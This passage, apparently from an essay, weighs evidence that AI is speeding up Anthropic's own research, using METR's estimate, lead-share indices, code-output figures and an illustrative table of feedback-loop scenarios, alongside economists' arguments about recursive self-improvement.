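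It is hard to guess from Anthropic's motives alone whether its figures are too high or too low. Rapid progress attracts investors, but crossing the threshold brings expensive security commitments and public alarm.

### Other measures of automated research

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". According to Patel, the figure rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which saves labour but makes the result depend on how accurately they assess Claude's role.

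In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extends the trend and says that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast depends on the shape of the curve. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass 90% in late 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of a technology, with the odds rising by the same factor every six months, it would pass 90% around the start of February 2027. Both curves fit the February and August figures, but neither allows for the chance that the last tasks are much harder to hand over than the first.

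The index also measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. Tadepalli's formula for weak links roughly connects the two. If AI could do 26% of research tasks instantly and gave no help with the rest, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast if the tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all. With his central elasticity of 0.61, the limit would be about 2.2. METR's estimate of AI's effect, 1.7, is between these limits. The two measurements are therefore compatible, but this is only a rough check because AI also assists with work that people lead, and supervising it takes time.

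Measures of code output show larger gains but are harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implied. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that every economic model he tried gave a gain of more than two in each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and only Claude had checked the mathematics. A simple illustration shows what the answer depends on. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to a power $c$, which represents the importance of coding in the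 job:

$$\text{gain in output} = 8^{c}$$

The gain is 2.8 if $c$ is 0.5 and 1.7 if $c$ is 0.25. If the new code also takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the increase is only fourfold, and the gain at $c = 0.5$ drops to 2. Even a correct figure for researchers would overstate the company's acceleration, for the same reason the Slack polls do.

OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' spending on AI. According to Patel, the heaviest 10% of users went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. At that rate, one researcher would use more than $2.5 million of AI a year. The company evidently considers the agents worth a great deal of computing power, but the figures measure an input to research, not its output. If each additional agent adds less than the one before, research output could have risen much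 less than sevenfold. The heaviest users are also the people most likely to have work that suits agents.

Naam points out that AI handles much shorter tasks in OpenAI's real work than METR's tests imply. This is consistent with METR's account of Anthropic. METR heard that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. AI that finishes only short tasks can still make a company faster, as long as people can check and combine its work.

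Public benchmarks had shown an acceleration before METR's assessment, but with a different cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented that method, so progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. This is also one reason to be careful about the remaining 20% in METR's estimate and about how confidently anyone can distinguish it from the other 80%.

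### A one-time speed-up or a self-sustaining loop

Even if METR is right that AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, the pace could stay there. Once every programmer has a good AI assistant, most of the gain from assistants has already happened. An intelligence explosion requires that the better models produced by faster research speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

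If the speed-up kept climbing, Rodriguez says, two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. In this sequence, the speed-up doubles with each two years' worth of progress. The table compares it with two slower possibilities, in which the speed-up stays at 2 or rises by 1 each time.

| Two years' worth of progress at the old pace | Speed-up stays at 2 | Speed-up rises by 1 each time | Speed-up doubles each time |
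|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Third | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 12 months | 4.8 months | 1.5 months |
| Total | 48 months | 30.8 months | 22.5 months |

The second column shows a one-time speed-up. In the third column, progress accelerates forever but never becomes vertical. In the last column, infinitely many rows would fit into 24 months. This is another vertical line, and it would need generation times to shrink towards zero. METR's measurement covers only the first row, where all three columns are the same.

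Anthropic's successive estimates don't show which column is right. Mowshowitz notes that the company reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Although the Haiku estimate of 1.7 and METR's 1.9 look like further increases, a difference of 0.2 is well within the margin of error, and both estimates are consistent with "at least 1.5". If they were averages over the same period, the newest models would have to be improving faster than the average.

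A feedback loop might weaken even as staff polls show larger productivity gains. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold gain in October was twice what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In the formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, raising labour productivity from six times to 12 times its old level speeds up research by only another 8%. With an elasticity of 1, the speedup is 41%. Employees at two companies could therefore report the same productivity gains while one company was near its ceiling and the other was still accelerating.

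METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and found no evidence of any. It therefore sees a significant risk that better AI will speed up progress even more. This part of the assessment matters most for take-off time, but it is also among the least certain, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. It is also possible that a bottleneck that is harmless when progress is twice as fast as before could become severe when it is ten times as fast.

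Economists had been more sceptical in September, when *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, found that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Naam's essay that month estimated that the feedback was five to ten times too weak, and Garicano and Imas later added their evidence that progress is becoming more expensive. Both September estimates came before METR's report. If METR's findings justified doubling Naam's estimate of the feedback's strength, the feedback would still be 2.5 to five times too weak.

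Mowshowitz disagrees with the sceptics and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The disagreement persists partly because the two sides are judging different quantities. METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving, while Naam estimated how much each improvement speeds up the next, and a company can move quickly even when that effect is small. But his estimate applies to a period when people still led most of the work. Once AI can replace people on the remaining tasks, the same improvement in AI could have a much larger effect, as the weak-links formula implies. Someone who thinks Claude will soon lead nearly all of Anthropic's research therefore has reason to expect the loop to strengthen.

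The comparison is even harder because Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period, so its doubled pace is not the pace it would have kept with a fixed stock of chips. METR would need to know how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms to learn whether software alone could sustain a take-off, but Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress from the public version.

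The reason for the redactions is also relevant to whether one project could get far ahead of the others. If describing what drives Anthropic's speed-up would help its rivals, research results still transfer easily between developers, as Hanson expected. But Anthropic is now withholding such results, as Yudkowsky thought a project would if its discovery were valuable enough. METR studied only Anthropic, and a similar assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could show whether they had sped up as much on their own.
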